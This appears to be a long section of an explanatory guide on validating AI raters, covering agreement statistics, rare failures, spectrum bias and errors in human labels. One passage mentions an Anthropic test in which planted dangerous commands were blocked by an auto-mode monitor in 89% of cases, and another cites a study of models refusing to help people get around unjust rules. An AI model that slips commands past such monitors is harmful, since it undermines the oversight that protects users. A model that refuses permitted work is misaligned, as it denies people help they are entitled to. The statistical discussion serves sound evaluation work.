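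### Statistics that repeat each other

Studies sometimes report several statistics as if each were separate evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on AI raters and identified which statistics are redundant. On yes-or-no data, five common ones are always equal: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation, for example, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, and ranking two possible verdicts only relabels them. For the cautious rater, all five are 0.70. Most of the surveyed papers that reported several correlations did so for graded scores, where the statistics do differ, so this is more a risk for checklist-style ratings than a widespread error.

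Kappa adds a little information because it equals the shared value of 0.70 only when the rater flags answers as often as people do, and is closer to zero otherwise. The cautious rater flags half as many answers as people do, so its kappa is 0.66.

F1, a popular measure in machine learning, is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). For the cautious rater it is 0.67. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with psychosis, chose kappa over F1 on the grounds that kappa suits unbalanced data. For very rare failures, the choice makes almost no difference, because F1 is close to kappa when correctly passed answers vastly outnumber everything else.

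F1, kappa and the correlations don't show whether a rater's errors are missed failures or false alarms. Suppose 10 of another 1,000 answers are harmful, and a rater flags all 10 along with 10 harmless ones. It has exactly the same agreement, kappa, correlation and F1 as the cautious rater, although it misses no harmful answers. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the full two-by-two table, or at least precision and recall (the machine-learning names for positive predictive value and sensitivity).

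If the rater may also answer "cannot assess", the paper has to explain how it handled those verdicts. In an example with 100 judgments, Rao and Callison-Burch get an accuracy of 71% by leaving out the "cannot assess" verdicts, 70% by counting them as "no" and 60% by treating them as a third verdict.

### Finding enough failures

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report, each with a confidence interval. Sensitivity is estimated only from the harmful answers, and just 20 of the 1,000 answers in the example are harmful. The 95% interval for sensitivity therefore runs from about 30% to 70% for the cautious rater and from about 70% to 97% for the eager rater. The eager rater's specificity is estimated from the 980 harmless answers, so it is known to within about one percentage point.

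When failures are rare, a random sample must be large to include enough of them. According to the tables in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, a medical statistics paper, estimating a sensitivity near 50% with an interval ten points wide takes 804 cases if half of them have the condition and 8,040 if 5% do. Either way, the sample needs 402 positive cases. If 2% of answers were harmful, a team would have to label about 20,000 answers to find that many harmful ones.

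Most teams instead look for places where failures are more common, and how they choose cases affects the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI may undermine people's independence, oversampled conversations that a model had predicted to be severe. This gives human labelers enough severe cases to check, but severe conversations that the model missed are less likely to be sampled, so the rater's sensitivity can look too high. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), a study of overconfident medical answers, avoided this problem by selecting 72 answers for clinicians to review according to what information the question lacked and how the prompt was worded, without looking at the AI rater's labels. The rater caught all six answers that the clinicians considered unsafe, but with so few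 cases, the interval for its sensitivity ran from 61% to 100%.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends also reviewing a sample of the answers the rater did not flag. That sample has to be large. Suppose a rater flags 400 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm that 180 of those are harmful. They then read 300 of the 9,600 answers it passed and find one harmful answer. At that rate, the rater missed an estimated 32 harmful answers, and its sensitivity is 85%. But finding one in 300 is compatible with about 1 to 177 missed answers, so the sensitivity could be as low as 50%.

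To interpret a search that finds nothing, a team also needs to know the rater's sensitivity. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI raters that search records of agents at work for faults in the test itself, such as broken tools or leaked answers. They assumed that people notice 80% of such faults. If 5% of the records contained a fault, the chance that a person would find none in 75 records would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75, or about 5%. An AI rater with a sensitivity of 50% would have to read about 120 records for the chance to be that low.

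### AI validators for grammar benchmarks

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested whether AI raters could check a benchmark's labels. The rare failures in this case are wrong labels. The benchmarks consist of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. A language model gets a pair right if it gives the sentence labeled acceptable a higher probability than the other. Native speakers sometimes reject the label, so benchmark makers pay people to check them.

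About 20 people judged each of 348 English sentence pairs, and 12 people judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. A label counted as unsupported if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then chose the better sentence in every pair, as the people had done, and also rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5.

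To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu shuffled the order of each pair's judges and formed panels from the first judge, the first three and the first five. They scored both the panels and the AI raters against the remaining judges, who served as the human reference. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. The English results follow.

| | Agreement with remaining judges | Sensitivity to unsupported labels | Positive predictive value |
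|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Three people | 0.919 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| AI models choosing a sentence | 0.937–0.953 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.21–0.36 |
| AI models rating each sentence | 0.812–0.901 | 0.38–0.52 | 0.09–0.19 |

When choosing between sentences, all three models agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did. But they found at most a fifth of the unsupported labels, while a single person found nearly half. Their agreement is unimpressive because a validator that accepted every label would have reached an agreement of about 0.945.

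A single person is a poor detector too, since about five out of six of their flags were wrong. Youden's J, roughly calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3 for one person and less than 0.2 for each model choosing a sentence. It was also about 0.3 for Claude and Gemini when they rated sentences separately. In French the gap was much smaller, with a sensitivity of 0.38 to 0.46 for the models choosing a sentence and 0.50 for one person.

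Before seeing any AI output, Tang and Qu registered a rule that they would judge the AI raters worse than three people only if the best AI rater had a lower F1 than the three-person panel and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Only the English data counted, because the French judges disagreed too much with one another. The best AI rater's F1 was 0.077 lower, but with only 19 unsupported labels, the interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher. Under the registered rule, this was a "weak pass". The English comparison therefore doesn't establish that three people are better than the best AI rater, but it doesn't support replacing them either.

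The stronger finding is that the tested models were more likely to fail on the pairs that the AI raters wrongly flagged. Tang and Qu ran ten small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both benchmarks. They considered only pairs whose labels people supported, so any flag was a false alarm. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on those it had accepted, with an interval from 15.8 to 22.1. Seven AI validators were compared: three models with two methods each, and a panel of all three. Accuracy was lower on the flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of tested model and validator. In one French pair, 92% of the human judges preferred "copinages" to the borrowed English word "plugs", but six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right.

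Deleting the pairs that Gemini flagged raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random did not change it. Some of that increase is legitimate, since pairs with unsupported labels are also hard for models. But only 85 of the 426 French pairs that Gemini's ratings would remove had unsupported labels. Every tested model also scored higher, by an average of 3.4 points, on the benchmark filtered by Gemini than on the one filtered by people. On the English pairs, the two filters led to the same average score.

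Pairs that people flag by mistake are also hard for models. Tang and Qu found that flagged pairs were harder by 13.7 points when one person did the flagging and by 21.7 points when three did. This gap was larger for every AI validator's flags than for one person's, but for the models rating sentences it was about the same as for three people's. A replication on 756 Dutch pairs, with the method fixed beforehand, again found that flagged pairs were harder, by 13.4 points, but only one of the seven validators had a clearly larger gap than a single person.

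Tang and Qu suggest that the AI validators and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their data can't prove this. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the problem affects claims about how well models know the grammar. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges. This would avoid deleting hard but valid pairs, but it would not catch the unsupported labels that the AI rater accepted.

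### Errors concentrated in one kind of verdict

A high overall agreement rate can also hide frequent errors in one type of verdict. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patients' records and tested whether the notes it then wrote revealed sensitive diagnoses such as HIV. GPT-5 rated the notes. On a random sample of 300, it agreed with a human annotator 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. It caught all 32 disclosures the annotator found, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false alarms.

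The researchers then looked at the evidence GPT-5 had cited. In 18 of the positive verdicts it had relied only on symptoms, and 15 of those were wrong. The researchers had instructed GPT-5 to count symptoms as disclosure. An annotator reviewed all 1,084 symptom-only positive verdicts on the model's notes and reversed 890 of them, or 82%. Some reversals may be debatable because the annotator was checking GPT-5's cited evidence, not reading the notes afresh, but the reversal rate is almost the same as the error rate in the blinded sample. Because the errors had one identifiable cause, the team could correct them by reviewing a small part of the data.

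### What misses and false alarms cost

Percentage agreement treats one miss and one false alarm as equally bad. Medicine has a way to weigh them differently, called decision curve analysis. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. At 20% he accepts four chances of an unnecessary biopsy for one chance of finding a cancer, so a missed cancer must be four times as bad to him as an unnecessary biopsy. For a threshold t,

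net benefit = [hits − false alarms × t / (1 − t)] / number of cases.

The eager rater catches eight more harmful answers than the cautious rater and raises 30 more false alarms. It is the better choice if one miss is worse than 3.75 false alarms, which means a threshold below about 21%. If a person only has to spend a minute reading each flagged answer, most teams would accept 30 more false alarms to catch those eight answers, and the eager rater's lower agreement doesn't matter. If a flag automatically suspends someone's account, the cautious rater may be better.

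When a failure is very rare, most of the cases that even an accurate rater flags are false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Among 100,000 users, a rater with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 63 and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

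High sensitivity is of little use if the rater flags nearly everything. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of harmful content but also flagged 85% of harmless content, for a J of 0.07. Another small model, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of harmful content and flagged 10% of harmless content, for a J of 0.36. If reviewers used Llama to filter the 1,000 answers, they would still have to read about 850 of them.

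A rater that disagrees with people fairly often can still save them work if its errors are all of one kind. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether models refuse to help people get around unjust rules, the AI rater reported harm too readily, and its kappa was only 0.56 with one reviewer and 0.50 with the other. But whenever it found no harm, the reviewers' consensus was also no harm, so people would need to check only its positive verdicts. A high negative predictive value is easy to achieve when harm is rare, though. The rater that approves everything has a negative predictive value of 98%, so a team should confirm that sensitivity is high as well.

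Raising false alarms to avoid misses is more dangerous when the goal is measurement. In the 1,000 answers, the eager rater would report a harm rate of 4.8% and the cautious one 1%, when the true rate is 2%. Afrasyab's rater, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 49.3% of answers as unsafely overconfident, but only 24.7% when a prompt told models to list missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of the same answers showed a drop of 13.1 points, about half as large. Clinicians put GPT-5.4-nano's specificity at only 55% in the answers they reviewed. That figure can't hold for the whole experiment, because a rater that wrongly flags 45% of safe answers could not report a rate as low as 24.7%. GPT-5.4-nano's specificity must have been much higher on the answers to the new prompt, so part of the measured improvement may come from a change in the rater's errors.

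## How the mix of easy and hard items changes a rater's accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity change when failures become harder to spot or when harmless items look more like failures. They don't change merely because failures become rarer, which makes them more dependable than kappa.

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of items in the same way. Suppose an AI rater is right about 97% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. If 90% of the items are easy, its accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%. If only half are easy, its accuracy is 78.5%, so two teams could correctly publish different figures for the same rater.

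The mix can also determine which of two raters looks better. Suppose a second rater is right about 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 92.5% on the first mix, 0.8 points below the first rater's, and 82.5% on the second mix, 4 points above the first rater's. The second rater is the better choice whenever more than a sixth of the items are hard.

### Plainly sick and plainly healthy patients

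Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, investigated why many medical tests looked excellent at first and then proved of little use. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that researchers hoped would reveal bowel cancer. Early results were impressive largely because the cancer patients studied had advanced disease. But doctors most need help with early cancers, which often don't raise the antigen level, and with patients whose symptoms come from another illness, which can raise it.

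Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how much such designs flatter a test. They analyzed 218 evaluations using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is

[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group produced odds ratios about three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of the patients doctors would normally test. A test with 80% sensitivity and specificity has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 is equivalent to raising both figures to about 87%.

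A team makes the same mistake with an AI rater if it builds a test set from openly harmful answers and everyday harmless ones. This leaves out answers whose harm is hard to notice, and harmless answers about poisons or explosives that a rater might flag by mistake. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands has the first of these gaps, because every planted command was clearly dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, but that rate is little guide to how often it would block commands that are dangerous only in a particular context.

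Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, distinguished a spectrum effect from spectrum bias. A spectrum effect is variation in a test's accuracy between groups of patients. If a test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones, both figures are true and worth knowing. Spectrum bias occurs when a study's mix of patients gives a misleading picture of how well the test will work in its intended use.

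A study can therefore mislead by using cases that are too hard as well as too easy. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays and scans and described the set as "deliberately spectrum-biased". They wanted to test claims of expert-level AI that often rested on common conditions with clear visual signs. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, while GPT-5, the best of five AI models from August 2025, scored 30%. Those models were far behind the radiologists on difficult images, but 30% is not an estimate of GPT-5's accuracy in an ordinary clinic. The models are also several generations old.

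### Rarer failures, harder failures and missing ambiguous cases

It is easy to confuse a change in how common failures are with a change in how hard they are to detect, and to confuse either with the removal of ambiguous cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, 90 openly and 10 subtly. An AI rater catches 97% of the openly harmful answers and 60% of the subtly harmful ones. Of the 900 harmless answers, 50 are borderline, and the rater wrongly flags 30 of those and 15 of the other 850.

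| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 answers | 93.3% | 95.0% | 67.5% |
| Harmful answers half as common | 93.3% | 95.0% | 49.5% |
| Half of the harmful answers subtle | 78.5% | 95.0% | 63.6% |
| Subtle and borderline answers left out | 97.0% | 98.2% | 85.3% |

When harmful answers become half as common, only the positive predictive value changes, and a team can calculate the new value without collecting any labels. When half of the harmful answers are subtle, sensitivity falls. The team can predict by how much only if it already knows the rater's sensitivity for openly harmful answers and for subtly harmful ones.

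In the last row, the only change is that the researchers have dropped 60 answers, perhaps because human reviewers disagreed about them. All three figures improve, but the rater is the same and will still have to rate answers like those 60 when the team uses it.

Dropping contested items can have a large effect on real data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 AI raters choose the better of two responses in 50,013 pairs. On average, two raters agreed on 74.0% of the pairs. The researchers also picked out the 23% of pairs on which at least a third of the raters with a definite verdict had chosen the less popular response. Agreement on those was 49.8%, which implies about 81% on the rest. Anyone who discarded the contested pairs would gain 7 points of agreement without improving a single rater. (The low figure for contested pairs is no discovery about the raters, since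 the researchers selected the pairs for disagreement.)

An item can be ambiguous even when its qualities are easy to perceive. In one of the pairs, about home workouts, 19 raters split 8 to 11 over which response was better. Yet all 19 found the same response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other response more insightful. The raters apparently disagreed only about how much each quality should count. By contrast, a mathematical proof with a subtle mistake is hard to judge but has a definite answer, which a better rater could find. Settling the workout dispute requires somebody to decide whether specific advice matters more than insight.

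For the radiology benchmark, Datta and colleagues chose difficult images but excluded any that did not support a single, unambiguous diagnosis, so disagreement about the right answer can't explain the models' low scores.

### Harder problems and stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the effect of difficulty on problems with known answers. They took 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. Fifteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the average share of attempts that succeeded, and divided the problems into four equal groups from hardest to easiest.

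Each of the 15 models then acted as a rater. It read answers written by all 15 and decided whether each was correct, without seeing the official answer. For each problem and model, the raters saw 8 of the 64 answers, with 4 correct and 4 wrong where possible. If the aim is to detect wrong answers, a rater's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it rejects and its specificity is the share of correct answers it accepts. (Zhou and colleagues use the opposite convention.)

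As the problems got harder, specificity fell steadily in all three subjects, meaning that the raters rejected a larger share of correct answers. Sensitivity showed no clear trend.

The likely reason is that the raters tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the rater's own solution is more often wrong, which makes a correct answer look like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check for this in GPT-4o's written reasoning. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the check found a mistake in the solution GPT-4o had worked out. GPT-4.1-mini can also make mistakes, so that percentage has an unknown error.

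On multiple-choice questions, this method of judging can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the rater always picks one of the two wrong ones at random. It will reject every correct answer, because none matches its own, and accept wrong answers half the time, when they happen to match. Its specificity is 0, its sensitivity is 0.5 and its Youden's J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found raters doing worse than chance on hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options, and they offer this explanation.

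As the model that wrote the answers got stronger, specificity rose slightly but sensitivity dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger open models, rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer.

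Weak models often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or never gave a final answer. Stronger models made these errors less often, and their wrong answers were more likely to be coherent arguments that overlooked a case near the start. Some of the drop in sensitivity may also come from mistakes in the answer key. The key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model disagrees with it than when a weak model does, so a rater that accepts the strong model's answer may be right.

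A drop like this can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an older model gets 40% of problems wrong and a newer one 20%. If the rater's specificity is 95% for both, and its sensitivity is 68% for the older model and 17% for the newer, the measured error rates are 30.2% and 7.4%. The true error rate halves, but the measured one falls by about three quarters. The rule that a measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by J does not hold here, because the rater's J is different for each model.

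The same pattern affects raters that filter answers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and many of its benchmarks are too easy for current models. The main patterns also appeared in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and in the newest kind of rater tested, two models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning models differed only in that their sensitivity also rose as problems became easier, but they still missed more of the errors that strong models made.

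More recent grammar experiments by Tang and Qu, which used newer raters, partly support this. False alarms were concentrated on the harder sentence pairs, which resembles the fall in specificity on hard problems. But the experiments don't test whether today's best raters miss the subtle errors of today's best models.

### Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for AI raters

A team that wants enough hard items in its test set has to decide which items are hard. It could pick the items people disagree on, but these may not be the ones AI raters tend to get wrong.

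In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. Cong and colleagues had 17 open AI models do the same.

A low score doesn't make a summary hard to judge, since a terrible summary may be very easy to score. The researchers therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, to predict the score that each rater would give:

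log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ reflects how hard it is to score well on a dimension such as coherence, and τ_c reflects how hard it is to get from score c to the next one up. The researchers fitted the model to the human and AI scores separately. For each summary and dimension, they averaged the distances between the predicted and actual scores and called the result residual hardness. If the model predicts 4.2 from a lenient rater and 3.6 from a strict one, but the raters actually give 5 and 2, the distances are 0.8 and 1.6 and the residual hardness is 1.2.

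The human and AI estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.371 across the summaries. For residual hardness, calculated for each summary on each dimension, the correlation was only 0.089. Using only the experts and the AI models with at least 7 billion parameters raised the correlation for quality to 0.688, but for hardness it was still only 0.092.

These correlations probably understate how much the two kinds of difficulty overlap. Each human value of residual hardness is an average of eight distances, and noise in such small averages pulls a correlation towards zero. The differences between dimensions are harder to explain by noise. Cong and colleagues called an item hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. On consistency, 74.7% of the items were hard for the AI raters and 50.8% were hard for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the AI raters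 and 57.3% for people. The two groups differed little on fluency and relevance.

Residual hardness measures how unpredictable the scores are, not how wrong they are. If every AI rater overrates a summary by the same amount on all four dimensions, the statistical model raises its estimate of the summary's quality, and the residual hardness stays low. AI raters often share mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did, so an item can look easy for them even when they all get it wrong. The largest model in the study also had only 14 billion parameters, and larger models may not have the same trouble with consistency.

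Still, a test set enriched only with items that divide people could contain too few of the items that AI raters find difficult. A team can avoid this by measuring difficulty for both. It can measure difficulty for people by how much reviewers disagree or how long they take, and difficulty for AI raters by how much several models disagree or, as Zhou and colleagues did, by how often models solve the problem. Items that are easy for people but hard for AI raters are especially useful, because the human labels are dependable there and the AI's are most likely to be wrong. Cong and colleagues could partly predict these items from features such as length, wording and the number of digits and negations.

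### Judging research proposals

Some of the judgments that AI developers would most like to automate are hard for experts too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

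Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They reported how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

In the first round of scoring, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair just 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by keeping only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Agreement rose further when they also required the two scores to differ by at least 2 points. In MT-Bench, an early benchmark for AI raters, humans and AI likewise agree more often when one model is much better than the other.

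TASTE is therefore a set of hard items from which the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. This was reasonable because a label is useless as a reference if other experts endorse it about half the time. But the human figure of 77% applies only to clear cases. If an AI model had to rank every proposal in a laboratory, most of the pairs would be of the kind excluded from TASTE, and there may be no expert consensus on those to match.

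With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, and every other model fell within that range. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers would be roughly 4 to 30 points. The real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The human estimate also leaves out ties and covers only 85 of the pairs, but counting the other seven as coin tosses would lower it to about 75%.

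The models' errors were partly systematic. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although the instructions for both the models and the researchers warned against this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, which is only about three pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussions. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analyzed, one of the researchers had misread the text. With more time, the researchers might find some of the hard pairs easy, and might change some of the labels.

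### Will stronger raters solve the problem?

The spectrum effect would disappear if AI raters improved until no item was hard for them. Some evidence supports this. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the models that solved more problems were also better at judging answers. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. A math problem that was hard for a rater in 2024 may be trivial for its successor.

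But the relationship between solving and judging depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were reliably better raters, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at around 0.65, equivalent to a J of 0.3, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely improved. However, none of the models solved much more than 60% of the hard problems, so a model that solved nearly all of them might be a much better rater.

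Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, but each model's average of sensitivity and specificity still differed from the other's by about 0.1. A model that could reach the right answer could still miss an error in another model's argument.

The models being judged are improving as well. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the judged models got stronger, because both raters missed more errors. For the newest models, this study can't show whether raters are improving faster than the models they judge.

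A later release didn't guarantee a better score on TASTE, either. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but scored within the range of guessing. Models that can do professional programming and advanced mathematics evidently don't pick up researchers' preferences automatically. For now, a team should assume that different items are hard for a stronger rater and check which ones.

### What a validation sample should contain

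Medical researchers avoid spectrum bias by studying consecutive or randomly sampled patients from the group in which doctors will use the test. A team validating an AI rater can likewise start with the model and kind of task that the rater will handle, then take either every output from a fixed period or a random sample. Examples picked as good illustrations of harm don't belong in that sample.

A purely random sample may contain too few hard items, so the team should divide the items into strata by difficulty and sample a larger share of the hard ones. Suppose 10% of items in actual use are hard, the team can afford 400 human labels, and the rater's accuracy is again 97% on easy items and 60% on hard ones.

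| | Random sample | Enriched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard items | 360 and 40 | 200 and 200 |
| 95% margin, easy items | ±1.8 points | ±2.4 points |
| 95% margin, hard items | ±15 points | ±7 points |
| 95% margin, overall accuracy | ±2.2 points | ±2.2 points |

The enriched sample more than halves the uncertainty about hard items and leaves the overall estimate almost as precise. The team must weight the results, though, because the raw accuracy in the enriched sample would be 78.5%, while the accuracy in actual use is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%. To weight them, the team needs to know what share of items in use are hard. That is simple if the strata depend on something a computer can measure for every item, such as length or how often models solve the problem. If the strata depend on human opinion, the team has to estimate the shares from a random sample, which adds some uncertainty.

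The team also has to define the strata without looking at the rater's verdicts. If "hard" means "the rater got it wrong", every rater's accuracy on hard items is zero. The team should keep ambiguous items in the sample as a separate stratum and report how the human reviewers split on them, so that readers can see how many there are and which way the rater tends to decide them.

Reporting results for each stratum lets other teams adapt the findings to their own mix of items. If a rater is 97% accurate on easy items and 60% accurate on hard ones, a team whose items are 30% hard can calculate an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60% = 85.9% without collecting new labels. The report also needs sensitivity and specificity for each stratum, with enough failures in each to estimate sensitivity.

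The calculation, like many statistical corrections for rater error, assumes that the rater's accuracy within each stratum stays the same. The drop from 68% to 17% in the study by Zhou and colleagues shows how wrong this assumption can be when the answers come from a different model. A team comparing two models should therefore report the rater's sensitivity and specificity for each, and it needs a fresh sample whenever a new model replaces an old one. A model changes continually during training, so a validation done at the start may not hold at the end.

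## When the human judgments are themselves wrong

Most of the calculations so far treat the human labels as correct. Suppose instead that people judge 90% of answers correctly, an AI rater judges 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no verdicts, they agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5% of answers) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%), for a total of 86%. A study that treats the human labels as the truth will therefore report 86% accuracy for the AI rater, less than the people's own 90%.

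Now suppose that the AI rater makes exactly the mistakes that people make. Agreement is then 100%, although the rater's accuracy is only 90%.

| Rater compared with the human labels | True accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater that is never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| AI rater with independent errors on 5% of answers | 95% | 86% |
| Second person with independent errors on 10% | 90% | 82% |
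| AI rater that repeats every human error | 90% | 100% |
| AI rater that repeats every human error and adds its own on another 5% | 85% | 95% |

Choosing by agreement would put both of the raters that copy human mistakes ahead of the one that makes none.

If people are wrong on a share h of the answers, the AI rater on a share a, and both on a share b, then

agreement = 1 − h − a + 2b.

A team that knows how often the AI rater agrees with people and how often people are wrong still can't calculate the AI rater's accuracy without knowing how often both make the same mistake. If they agree 86% of the time and people are wrong 10% of the time, the AI rater's accuracy could be as low as 76%, if it repeats every human mistake, or as high as 96%, if it repeats none.

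Rare failures make the distortion worse. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a flawless diagnostic model and checked it against imperfect labels. When 10% of patients were ill and the labels marked every ill patient but also 10% of the healthy ones, the flawless model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. The arithmetic is the same for human labels. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and people flag all of those plus 90 harmless ones, a perfect AI rater flags only 100 of the 190 and seems to miss nearly half the harm. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for labels with 95% specificity, but that would produce 69%.)

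### Correcting for known human errors

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how human errors affect estimates of an AI rater's accuracy. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and people accept 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, they accept 720 + 20 = 740. The model that wrote the answers then seems to be 74% accurate instead of 80%.

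An AI rater that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones scores much worse in the comparison. It accepts 85 of the 260 answers that people rejected, so it appears to accept 33% of wrong answers. But 76 of those 85 were correct answers that people had rejected by mistake.

A team that knows the human error rates can undo the damage. The model's true accuracy is

(share people accept − share of wrong answers they accept) / (share of correct answers they accept − share of wrong answers they accept),

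or (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. A similar calculation recovers the AI rater's 95% and 5% from two observed figures: the share of answers that both accept and the share that only the AI rater accepts.

The second calculation requires the human and AI errors to be independent among correct answers and among wrong ones, considered separately. Within each group, the AI rater must be no more likely to err on answers that people misjudged than on the rest. Suppose an AI rater has exactly the same error rates as the people, but repeats a fifth of their mistakes instead of the tenth expected by chance. The correction would give an acceptance rate of 92% for correct answers and only 4% for wrong ones, which would make the AI rater look clearly better than the people when it is exactly as good.

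Choi and colleagues derive these formulas but don't try them on real human labels, since their experiments use multiple-choice questions with known answers. A team has to estimate the human error rates from items whose true answers it has established some other way. Any uncertainty in those rates remains, however many more answers people label. If nobody knows how reliable the people are and each answer has only one label, the team can't determine the true accuracy without further assumptions.

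### What medicine does without a perfect reference

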